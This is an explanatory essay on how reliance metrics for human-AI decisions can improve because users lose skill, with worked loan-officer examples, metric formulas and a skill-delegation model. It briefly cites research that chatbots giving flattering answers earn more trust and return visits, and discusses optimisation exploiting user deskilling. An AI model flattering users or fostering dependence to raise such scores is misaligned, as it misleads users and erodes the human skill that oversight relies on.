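# Gaming calibrated-reliance metrics by changing users instead of improving the AI

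## What reliance metrics measure and how they could be gamed

A reliance metric measures how well people use an AI's advice. The score rises when people follow the AI where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. Researchers use these metrics to compare interfaces and explanations, and a good score should mean that a person and an AI decide well together. But the score depends on both the person and the AI. Gaming the metric means raising the score by changing the person while the AI stays the same.

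Suppose a loan officer works with an AI that recommends approving or refusing each application, and she accepts every recommendation. In her first year she knows the local businesses well, and her own judgement on applications from small firms is better than the AI's. She over-relies on the AI, because she should overrule it on many of those applications. A year later she still accepts everything, but she has not assessed an application herself for months, and her judgement on small firms is now worse than the AI's. Because she would no longer do better by overruling the AI on any kind of application, accepting everything is now the correct policy, and she gets a perfect reliance score. Her score has improved only because her judgement has declined. The AI makes the same errors as before, and the bank's loans are no better.

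The verdict reverses because of how some metrics define correct behaviour. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers only cases where the person and the AI disagree. It defines the appropriate level of reliance as the share of those cases in which an ideal decision-maker with the same information would side with the AI. Siding with the AI more often than that counts as over-reliance, and less often counts as under-reliance. The ideal decision-maker has to choose between the AI's answer and the person's, so the appropriate level depends on how good the person's answers are.

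Other metrics treat the loan officer differently. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's 2024 Microsoft research synthesis, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, contrasts two ways of grading reliance. Outcome grading counts accepting any wrong output as a mistake. Strategy grading asks whether the user should have expected the AI to do better than they would. In an example the synthesis takes from the researchers Fok and Weld, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, so following the AI seems sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Under strategy grading, accepting the AI's recommendations stops being a mistake for the loan officer once her skill falls below the AI's, but outcome grading still penalizes her for each wrong recommendation she accepts.

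### From more trust to calibrated trust

*Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable, while reliance is a behaviour. Either can exist without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may also distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

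Accidents have shown that designers are wrong to aim for as much trust as possible. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers that would have helped them. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of useful automation "disuse". Most researchers now call them over-reliance and under-reliance.

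Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They proposed calibration as the standard, meaning the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They also required resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates high capability from low. A driver who trusts a driving aid moderately in both sunshine and fog may be about right on average, but has poor resolution and will rely on the aid too much in fog and too little in sunshine.

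Questionnaires about trust cannot establish whether people rely on a system at the right moments, so researchers turned to scoring behaviour. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, treats appropriate reliance rather than trust as the field's key objective. Researchers agree less on how to score it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found three competing definitions. Two of them differ on cases where the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer are all wrong. The older "traditional" definition, used in ten of the studies, counts these cases as over-reliance. The "appropriateness" definition, used in another ten, excludes them because the user had no correct answer to defend. Under this newer definition, a user who loses skill therefore also changes which mistakes enter the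 score.

### Goodhart's law and the four inputs to a reliance score

A reliance score is a proxy for whether people and AI systems will keep making good decisions together, which is harder to observe. Such proxies are common. *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) gives the example of a video site that uses watch time as a proxy for user satisfaction. A proxy can work well until someone tries to raise its value. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure "for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*).

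A reliance score depends on four inputs: the AI, the user's unaided skill, the task mix (the proportions of different kinds of task that reach the user and the AI), and the reliability signals that the user uses to judge how much to rely on the AI. The loan officer's case involved only the user's skill, but the task mix and the reliability signals can matter just as much.

Simulations best illustrate how the task mix can affect a reliance metric. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), over-reliance among simulated users rose from about 0.02 to 0.38 as tasks got harder. On hard tasks, replacing a poor AI with a good one lowered it from 0.38 to 0.16. A sensitivity analysis, which ranks inputs by how much they change the result, gave task difficulty a weight of 0.29 and AI quality a weight of 0.12. In this simulation, changing the tasks could therefore reduce measured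 over-reliance more than improving the AI could.

The same simulations also show that a lower over-reliance score can accompany a greater loss from users' reliance errors. The highest over-reliance, 0.280, occurred with a poor AI on hard tasks, but the loss there was moderate (0.167) because the users would have done badly alone too. A good AI on hard tasks produced the highest loss, 0.441, with over-reliance of only 0.119. The users were simulated, so the numbers should not carry much weight, but they illustrate a real possibility. A manager choosing between those two settings by the over-reliance score would pick the one with the greater loss.

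Reliability signals include stated confidence, explanations, and the successes and errors a user happens to see. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes confidence scores as a common way to help people judge the AI's suggestions case by case. But people also respond to features with no obvious link to how good a system is. Lee and See collected findings that cool colours and a balanced layout make people trust an interface more, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A designer can therefore affect when people rely on an AI without changing its accuracy.

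If the score rises because the AI has become more accurate, the metric is working as intended. A rise from any of the other three inputs is ambiguous, because good and bad changes can produce the same score. A training course may have made users better, or an accurate confidence display may have shown them where the AI is weak. But users may instead have lost so much skill that following the AI in everything really is their best policy. The product may have steered them toward tasks that are easy for the AI, so that fewer hard cases enter the score. Or someone may have altered the reliability signals so that users follow and overrule the AI in the pattern that scores well, although the AI is no more reliable than before.

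Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a mechanism that closely fits this kind of gaming. An agent with an incentive to raise a metric finds a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant when it was designed, and changes that cause instead of the one the designers had in mind. Skill, tasks and signals are such constants in most reliance research, because participants have little time to lose a skill during a session and the experimenter chooses the tasks and the display. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a related objection to calibration itself. They argue that calibration presupposes a stable reference point, but an AI in real use may change its user's beliefs, preferences or goals and so shift that point. In their view, empirical studies avoid the problem by imposing an artificial stability.

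How much damage this does depends on what the score leaves out. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a metric too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when a proxy omits something that matters, optimisation will sacrifice large amounts of it for tiny gains in the proxy. Users' unaided skill is plausibly one such omission. Raees and Papangelis note that studies mostly record expertise as a fixed self-report, which cannot show a decline. For the loan officer's bank, the higher score is useless for today's loans, and it becomes harmful if the bank is relying on her to notice when the AI starts to fail.

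### Drift and optimisation

Reliance metrics can be gamed without anyone intending to make users worse. In Goodhart's law, an optimiser is anything that pushes a metric up, such as a training algorithm, a product team running experiments, or selection in a market. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* treats competitive pressure in a society as the counterpart of optimisation pressure in an AI system. If hospitals bought whichever diagnostic tool had the best reliance scores, a tool could win contracts because its users happened to lose skill faster, even if neither its makers nor the hospitals ever learned that this was the reason.

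A reliance score can also rise through drift, as a by-product of ordinary use with no optimiser at work. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a learner who hands over more work when the AI performs better, and whose skill grows with practice and decays without it. From some starting points, the learner ends up delegating everything, with skill at its minimum. Anyone who measured reliance at that point would find that following the AI every time was correct. Nothing in the model targets a reliance score, and the result does not depend on a misaligned incentive.

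Optimisation adds a step in which some process compares versions of a product, or settings of a model, and keeps the one with the higher score. If version B scores higher than version A because B's users practise less, the process keeps B, and it needs no information about why B scored higher. Drift depends on people's habits and can lower a score as easily as raise it. Optimisation favours whichever way of raising the score is easiest, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much optimisation power is applied. Drift and optimisation also require different evidence. A study showing that people lose skill when they use an AI is evidence for drift, but it does not show that a training algorithm or a product team would find that loss and exploit it.

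*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that bonuses can greatly change how much people rely on an AI without any change to the AI. In its experiment, reliance meant accepting the AI's suggestion without trying to solve the problem oneself. Participants without a bonus did this 50.5% of the time. A static bonus cut the figure to 13.0%, and a bonus that varied with the value of human input on each task cut it to 19.9%. Over-reliance fell where humans were better than the AI, as intended. But reliance also fell where the AI was better, from 73.4% without a bonus to 29.7% with the static bonus and 52.3% with the varying one. Participants' comments confirmed that some were gaming the incentive.

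### Who would set a reliance target

There are few clear examples from 2025 and 2026 of a live product using a reliance score as a target. Most of the measurement happens in research, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices or crowd workers. But researchers are building scores that would be easy to optimise. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes an indicator of calibrated trust based on contextual bandits, which are algorithms that learn which choice works best in which circumstances. Software can calculate the indicator from past decisions and their outcomes, without asking users anything.

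Passi and colleagues warn that inappropriate reliance can lead people to abandon a product, which gives AI developers a commercial reason to care about it. They suggest testing whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The developer evaluation closest to a reliance target is "Emotional Reliance", a test introduced in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In November 2025, OpenAI made such tests part of its safety review before releasing GPT-5.1. The test concerns unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, not the acceptance of advice. OpenAI uses a language model to grade whether ChatGPT's answers break company policy, so users might become more or less dependent without changing the result.

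Developers also gain when people rely on their products more, whether or not they should. Platformer, a technology newsletter, described research in which people rated flattering answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to return for advice. A metric under which heavy reliance gradually becomes correct would fit developers' interest in greater reliance.

Employers and regulators could also set targets, though it is unclear how far they already do. An employer might appraise staff on how often they correctly overrule an AI. A regulator that requires human oversight needs some evidence that the overseer does more than approve whatever the AI produces. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that such rules cannot work without precise metrics of over-reliance. They concede that evidence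 of harm from over-reliance on language models is still thin, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures. One difficulty is that a conversation with a chatbot often has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects its advice. If a regulator adopted a score like the one Guo and colleagues define, an overseer who could no longer judge the cases at all might pass by agreeing with the AI every time.

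## How the metrics are calculated and where the user enters the formulas

An overseer who always agrees with the AI will pass some reliance metrics and fail others. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that there is no agreed rate at which people should accept advice. Researchers therefore define over-reliance and under-reliance by whether the AI was right. More recent studies also consider whether the user was right, which makes the score depend partly on the user's skill.

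### A worked example

Suppose the loan officer and the AI both assess 1,000 applications, each of which should be either approved or refused. Half are of kind A (personal loans) and half of kind B (loans to small firms), and she knows which kind each one is. The AI is right on 95% of A and 70% of B. On her own, she is right on 80% of A and 90% of B. Within each kind, her errors are independent of the AI's. She writes down her own answer, sees the AI's, and adopts the AI's whenever the two differ.

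| Her first answer | AI's advice | Kind A | Kind B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 380 | 315 | 695 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 35 | 130 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 135 | 155 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |

With only two options, she and the AI disagree exactly when only one of them is right, which happens 285 times. Because she always gives way, her final accuracy is the AI's accuracy, 82.5%. She would have scored 85% without any AI. She would do best by following the AI on personal loans and keeping her own answers on small firms, which would make 475 + 450 = 925 decisions right. Attainable team accuracy is therefore 92.5%, and her over-reliance lowers accuracy to 10 percentage points below that level.

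### Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations the user accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right recommendations the user rejects. The AI is wrong on 175 applications and the loan officer ends up with its answer on all of them, so her over-reliance rate is 100%. Her under-reliance rate is zero because she rejects none of the right recommendations.

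Raees and Papangelis give a different formula under the same name. They count the correct first answers that the user changed to wrong ones on the AI's advice, then divide by all initial disagreements. For the loan officer, that is 155/285, or 54%. The choice of denominator determines whether the score can improve when she gets worse.

In a two-option task, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice is the same thing as making the right final decision. So a study that scores appropriate reliance this way is really measuring accuracy, and accuracy can rise without anyone becoming more discerning. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out by how much. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *A* the user's adherence, meaning the share of recommendations that the user's final decisions match. If the user cannot tell right advice from wrong, expected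 accuracy is

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *A*.

With an AI that is right 82.5% of the time, every 10-point increase in adherence adds 6.5 points of accuracy, and a persuasive display would be enough to increase adherence.

This may be what happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that added natural-language explanations to an AI's advice. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often they followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

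Schoeffer and colleagues deal with this by measuring how much people rely on the AI separately from how well they choose when to rely on it. They count adherence above the AI's accuracy as over-reliance and adherence below it as under-reliance. The loan officer's adherence is 100% and the AI is right 82.5% of the time, so she over-relies by 17.5 percentage points. Schoeffer and colleagues score people's choices with *Q*, which places the user's accuracy between the worst and best possible at that level of adherence. If an AI is right on 7 cases out of 10 and the user follows it on 7, the user can get 4, 6, 8 or 10 decisions right, depending on which 7 they follow. *Q* is 0 for 4 right decisions and 1 for 10.

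The paper uses two imaginary explanations to show why both numbers are needed. Each raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, so they look equal on accuracy alone. But one lowers adherence from 50% to 30% and raises *Q* to 1, while the other raises adherence to 90% and lowers *Q* to 0, because every override is now a mistake. For the loan officer, *Q* is undefined. Someone who accepts every AI recommendation can reach only one accuracy, so the best and worst possible results are the same and the formula becomes 0/0.

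Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to any rate that depends on how individual cases turn out. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI gives the same recommendation on both, and one borrower defaults while the other repays. Grading by outcome counts following the AI as appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer strategy grading, which judges reliance by what the user could have expected.

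That expectation depends on what the user knows. If the loan officer knew only that she is right 85% of the time overall and the AI 82.5%, she should ignore the AI. If she also knew that the AI is strong on personal loans and weak on loans to small firms, she should follow it only on personal loans. In both cases, the right strategy depends on her own accuracy as well as the AI's.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

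Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had a different complaint about the older rates. When a user's final answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the user took the advice or would have given that answer anyway. They therefore ask people to decide once before seeing the advice and once after, and they drop every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. What remains gives two ratios:

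- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user was first wrong, the AI was right and the user switched to the right answer, divided by all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user was first right, the AI was wrong and the user kept the right answer, divided by all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong.

A perfect user would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. The loan officer's RAIR is 130/130 = 1 because she lets the AI correct every mistake she makes, and her RSR is 0/155 = 0 because she never corrects any of the AI's mistakes.

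Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people who were asked to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked 16 reviews per participant so that it was right on half and wrong on half. Without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 39%, while RSR, at 69%, did not change significantly. This pattern is better evidence of discernment than a rise in accuracy alone, because people who simply agreed with the AI more often should also have given up more of their right answers. But the evidence rests on few cases, because each participant saw only eight pieces of wrong advice, and only those where their first answer had been right could count towards RSR.

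The same researchers also propose a pass-or-fail test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the user and AI together do better than either does alone. The loan officer fails because she scores 82.5% with the AI and 85% without it.

People with very different levels of skill can score equally high on RAIR and RSR. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let them tell when it is right. Alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake 50%. Both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise classify the image themselves. Avery's team gets 82% right and Blake's 55%, yet their reliance is equally good by outcome grading, and both would have perfect RAIR and RSR. If Avery's skill fell to Blake's level, both scores would stay perfect.

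### Comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues think the usual definitions muddle two failings: relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and relying on it in the wrong cases. Their framework prices each failing in lost performance. It has several parts:

- The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the user's final answer is the AI's. The loan officer's is 100%.
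- The rational baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the human. Here it is 85%, her own accuracy.
- The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows the odds and picks the better of the two answers in each case. Here it is 92.5%.
- The difference between benchmark and baseline, Δ, is the most that combining the two can add. Here it is 7.5 points.

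The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 115 disagreements over personal loans and in none of the 170 over small firms. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 115/285, or about 40%, and the loan officer's reliance is 60 percentage points higher.

Guo and colleagues separate the two failings by imagining an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real user does but can choose the cases in which to do so. Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and this decision-maker's score (the constrained score), divided by Δ. Discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained score and the user's actual score, also divided by Δ. The loan officer follows the AI in every disagreement, so there are no cases to choose between and her constrained score equals her actual score of 82.5%. Her discrimination loss is therefore zero, and her reliance loss is 10/7.5,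 or 133%. Her reliance loss exceeds 100% because she does worse than she would by ignoring the AI.

By contrast, a colleague with the same skill who followed the AI in a random 40% of disagreements would have a perfect reliance level and zero reliance loss. Their accuracy would be about 84%, and their discrimination loss about 113%.

This pattern can also appear in real data. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

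*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives the best level of reliance from the user's skill. In its model, a worker has a chance *p* of being right on each case and hands the case to the AI if *p* is at or below a cut-off. The AI is right with probability κ. Raising the cut-off slightly from τ hands over the cases in which the worker's chance is τ, and expected accuracy on each of them changes by κ − τ. This change is positive until the cut-off reaches κ and negative afterwards, so accuracy rises and then falls as reliance increases. Among disagreements, accuracy peaks at a reliance level of F(κ), the share of cases in which the worker's chance of being right is below the AI's. When a worker loses skill, more cases fall below κ and the peak moves towards full reliance.

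### Calibration error

Calibration error measures the gap between how reliable a user believes the AI is and how reliable it is. It is calculated by averaging the absolute gap for each group of cases, weighted by group size. If the loan officer thinks the AI is right 82.5% of the time on every application, her error is zero when all applications are treated as one group, so this calculation misses her poor resolution. When applications are split by kind, she underestimates the AI's accuracy by 12.5 points on personal loans and overestimates it by 12.5 on small firms, so her error is 12.5 points.

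Her skill does not appear in this formula, so losing skill does not affect the result. The omission also limits the metric, because to decide when to follow the AI, she needs to know her own reliability as well as the AI's. A calibration error for her self-confidence can be calculated in the same way. It would detect a decline in her skill that she had not noticed, but it would return to zero once she lowered her confidence to match.

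The user's belief about the AI's accuracy is also hard to quantify. Schemmer and colleagues measured trust by asking participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale, and an average of 4.4 has no obvious equivalent in percentage accuracy. Average trust was almost the same with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45), although RAIR differed by nine points. Changing the reliability signals can also lower calibration error without helping users tell good advice from bad.

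### The same behaviour after the user loses skill

Suppose the loan officer's unaided accuracy falls to 60% on both kinds of loan, perhaps because she has stopped practising. The AI and the applications are the same, and she still adopts the AI's answer in every disagreement. Of the 435 disagreements there are now, the AI is right in 330, up from 130, and she is right in 105, down from 155. Even on small firms, the AI is right in 140 of 230 disagreements, so her best option is to follow it every time. Attainable team accuracy has fallen to 82.5%, which she was already achieving.

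| Metric | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 85% | 60% | Worse |
| Final accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | None |
| Appropriate reliance level | 40% | 100% | Now matches her behaviour |
| Reliance above the appropriate level | 60 points | 0 | Looks better |
| Final accuracy below attainable accuracy | 10 points | 0 | Looks better |
| Reliance loss | 133% | 0/0 | Undefined |
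| Discrimination loss | 0 | 0/0 | Undefined |
| Right answers abandoned, per disagreement | 54% | 24% | Looks better |
| Accuracy in disagreements | 46% | 76% | Looks better |
| Errors the AI corrected, per right recommendation | 16% | 40% | Looks better |
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 100% | 100% | None |
| RAIR | 1 | 1 | None |
| RSR | 0 | 0 | None |
| Adherence above the AI's accuracy | 17.5 points | 17.5 points | None |
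| Calibration error about the AI, by kind | 12.5 points | 12.5 points | None |

Some of the scores that improve compare her with the ideal decision-maker, whose score falls closer to hers when her answers get worse. Others pool all the disagreements into one denominator. Her decline adds 200 disagreements in which the AI is right and removes 50 in which she is right, so following the AI looks wiser on average. For this reason, over-reliance as calculated with Raees and Papangelis's formula drops by more than half, from 155/285 to 105/435. The raw number of right answers she gives up for wrong advice also falls by a third, only because she has fewer right answers to give up.

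The appropriate level can also change suddenly. Suppose her accuracy on personal loans stays at 80% and only her accuracy on small firms declines. When it reaches 71%, she should still keep her own answers on small firms, and the appropriate level is 36%. At 69%, the AI is more accurate than she is on small firms, and the appropriate level is 100%. Attainable accuracy falls by only half a point, from 83.0% to 82.5%. A dashboard that displayed over-reliance as distance from the appropriate level would show a severe problem disappearing after this two-point drop in her accuracy.

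Guo and colleagues measure mistakes by lost performance partly to avoid such jumps, but dividing by Δ causes a different problem. In the same gradual decline, reliance loss falls from 133% to 100% by the time her accuracy on small firms is 85%. It then stays at 100% until her accuracy reaches 70%, even though Δ, the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, shrinks to zero. Below 70%, Δ remains zero and both losses become 0/0. An undefined score is arguably right, since a person who adds nothing to the AI cannot combine with it well or badly. But software that treats an undefined loss as zero would report perfect reliance.

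Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was only marginally above the baseline. They concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. If a product's users lost skill, its benchmark would also move closer to its baseline.

The results also depend on how an analyst estimates the benchmark. Real cases such as hotel reviews are nearly all unique, so nobody can look up the odds for each one. Guo and colleagues offer an upper estimate, which assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known the outcome of each case, and a lower one, which groups similar cases. The table uses the lower estimate, with loans grouped by kind. With the upper estimate, the ideal decision-maker fails only when both answers are wrong, so the benchmark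 falls from 98% to 93%. The appropriate level rises from 46% to 76%, and reliance loss falls from 119% to 100%. Her score still improves, but by less, and it stays defined. Guo and colleagues used the upper estimate for their main reanalyses and checked the conclusions with the lower one.

RSR stays at zero when she loses skill because it counts only cases where she had the right answer and the AI did not. Losing skill shrinks that group from 155 to 105, which makes the score noisier, but does not change what she does within it. This depends on her treating all cases alike. If she always kept her own answer on personal loans and always adopted the AI's on small firms, the reverse of what she should do, her RSR would be 20/155, or 13%. If her accuracy on small firms then fell from 90% to 60%, many of the cases she handles badly would drop out of the denominator, and RSR would rise to 20/110,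 or 18%, with no change in her behaviour.

The share of wrong advice accepted is more robust, because its denominator is the AI's 175 errors, which the loan officer's skill cannot change. For a more independent user, it would even show the decline in skill. Someone with her original skill who always kept their first answers would match the AI's wrong advice in 20 of the 175 cases, or 11%. After the fall to 60%, they would match it in 70 cases, or 40%. Schemmer and colleagues criticise the older rates for counting such coincidences as reliance. That criticism is fair if the aim is to isolate how people respond to advice, but the coincidences also contain information about skill that RAIR and RSR discard.

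Final accuracy stays at 82.5%, but this is less reassuring because the loan officer never acts on her own judgement, so its quality cannot affect the result. In this example she also still fails the pass-or-fail test of Schemmer and colleagues, but only just. As her skill declines, the threshold she must exceed falls from 85% to 82.5%, which she now equals.

The metrics in the "looks better" rows adjust to the user's ability, which makes them more sensible for judging one person's decisions on one day. A trainee who had never been better than 60% accurate should always follow this AI, and it would be odd to mark the trainee down for doing so. Schoeffer and colleagues' comparison of adherence with AI accuracy does mark the trainee down, by finding 17.5 points of over-reliance in someone who cannot do any better. Skill loss doesn't distort that comparison only because it ignores skill, so it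 is sometimes a bad guide to how much someone should rely on the AI. The ability-adjusted metrics become misleading when someone compares scores over time, or between products that affect their users' skills differently, and treats a higher score as progress.

### What existing studies record

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, the most common metric. Thirteen reported over-reliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight under-reliance. Five reported accuracy in disagreements, which rises from 46% to 76% in the loan officer's case. Researchers use more than one formula for over-reliance, so a reader has to check the denominator to know whether a low figure could come from unskilled users.

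The review found that most studies apply their metrics to separate interactions and seldom follow how a user's reliance develops. Studies also rarely measure deskilling, even though most already collect the data they need to do so. Twenty of the 22 ask users for an answer before showing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers is an estimate of unaided skill. In the loan officer's case, that accuracy would fall from 85% to 60% while her other scores held steady or improved.

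First answers are a good estimate only if the AI has not already influenced them. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant worked with two AI models, one of which was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. The researchers showed 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so both appeared equally accurate, but the pattern of errors still mattered a great deal. RAIR was 0.12 with the skewed model and 0.55 with the balanced one, while RSR was 0.75 and 0.58 respectively.

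Participants who used the skewed model also named dengue more often in their first answers as the trials went on, before seeing the AI's advice on each patient. People who absorb an AI's mistakes in this way stop disagreeing with it on those cases, so the cases no longer count toward RAIR or RSR. If the loan officer came to share all the AI's errors about small firms, 135 of the 155 cases in which she could have corrected it would drop out of any score based on disagreements.

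All these calculations also assume that someone knows which answers were right. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) points out that the "right answer" in practice is usually a convenient stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. An AI that predicts re-arrest tends to rate young defendants as high-risk, while judges may treat youth as a reason for leniency. If a judge overrides the AI and the young defendant is later re-arrested, the override counts as under-reliance, even though the judge was weighing something the AI did not predict. Trying to reduce this "under-reliance" would push judges towards the AI's narrower goal.

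Lending has the same problem. Borrowers can default for reasons that have little to do with their creditworthiness, such as a natural disaster. A bank also observes repayment only on the loans it makes, so it cannot tell which row of the first table an application belongs in if the loan officer refuses it.

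## Loss of skill that makes heavy reliance correct

The example assumed that the loan officer's accuracy fell from 85% to 60%. Something has to make a real user lose skill and keep relying on the AI meanwhile. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, both happen because delegating work leaves the learner with less practice, and the resulting loss of skill is a reason to delegate still more.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

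In the model, a learner works through many similar tasks and delegates a share *d* of them to an AI whose skill, *a*, stays fixed. The learner's skill, *s*, ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 gives the best possible performance. Work done with skill *s* loses (1 − *s*)² in performance, so a learner with skill 0.5 loses 0.25 per task and one with skill 0.9 loses 0.01.

Skill changes at the rate

*s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − λ*ds*].

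The first term in the square brackets represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks the learner does alone and with how much is left to learn. The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with how much skill there is to lose. The decay rate λ sets the strength of forgetting. The factor in front keeps skill between 0 and 1.

Delegation changes at the rate

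*k* × *d*(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²].

The square brackets contain the learner's loss per task minus the AI's. The learner delegates more when the AI's loss is lower than their own, and less when it is higher. The constant *k* sets how quickly the learner reacts.

Suppose the AI's skill and the learner's skill are both 0.5, and the decay rate is 2. Because neither performs better, delegation initially stays constant. If the learner delegates a third of the tasks, learning (2/3 × 0.5) exactly offsets forgetting (2 × 1/3 × 0.5), so the learner's skill doesn't change either. But this balance is unstable. If the learner delegates 40%, learning is 0.30 and forgetting is 0.40, so the learner's skill falls below the AI's. Delegation then rises, and skill falls further. If the learner delegates 30%, learning is 0.35 and forgetting is 0.30, so the learner's skill rises above the AI's and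 delegation starts to fall.

Mathematicians call such a balance point a saddle, because the system returns to it from some directions and moves away from it in others. Almost every learner in the model ends up in one of two stable states, either full skill with no delegation or zero skill with full delegation. A curve through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to each state. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this boundary never slopes downward as skill rises. Beginners are therefore more fragile, because a modest amount of delegation can put them on the side that leads to zero skill, but even a very skilled learner can cross the boundary by delegating heavily enough.

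The split comes from the feedback between skill and delegation. If the learner delegated a fixed share *d* of tasks regardless of results, skill would settle at (1 − *d*)/(1 − *d* + λ*d*) from any starting point. With a decay rate λ of 2 and 20% of tasks delegated, that level is 0.67, so some skill fades from disuse but it doesn't fall to zero.

### The reliance score during the decline

All tasks in the model are alike, so a learner performs best today by delegating every task if the AI is more skilled and none if the learner is. For example, a learner with skill 0.6 who delegates 70% of tasks to an AI with skill 0.5 over-relies by 70 percentage points. This learner forgets much faster than they learn, so their skill drops quickly. With *k* at 3, the paper's default, they are still delegating about 67% of tasks when their skill falls below 0.5. The best amount of delegation then jumps from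 none to all, so the learner goes from over-relying by 67 points to under-relying by 33. They close this gap by delegating the remaining tasks.

| | Start | Final state with the AI | Final state without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Delegation | 70% | 100% | None |
| Best delegation at that skill | None | 100% | No AI available |
| Distance from best delegation | 70 points | 0 | No AI available |
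| Performance lost per task | 0.223 | 0.25 | 0 |

At the low-skill end, the learner's own work would lose 1 per task against the AI's 0.25, so a metric that compares the learner's behaviour with the best currently available gives full reliance a perfect score. Yet performance is worse than at the start, and much worse than if the learner had never had the AI and had kept practising. The metric does not account for the skill the learner would have had in that case.

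For learners who begin below the AI's skill, performance figures give no early warning either. Someone with skill 0.4 who delegates 30% has an average loss of 0.327 per task, compared with 0.36 working alone, so the AI appears to be helping. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this advantage always reverses eventually. It reverses even for learners who reach full skill, because delegation slows their progress toward it.

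Teaching people to rely appropriately on AI could speed up some people's loss of skill. An interface that made it easier to see whether the learner or the AI was performing better would raise *k* in the model. Learners more skilled than the AI would then cut back on delegating sooner, which protects them, but less skilled learners would delegate sooner and lose the practice that might have let them surpass it.

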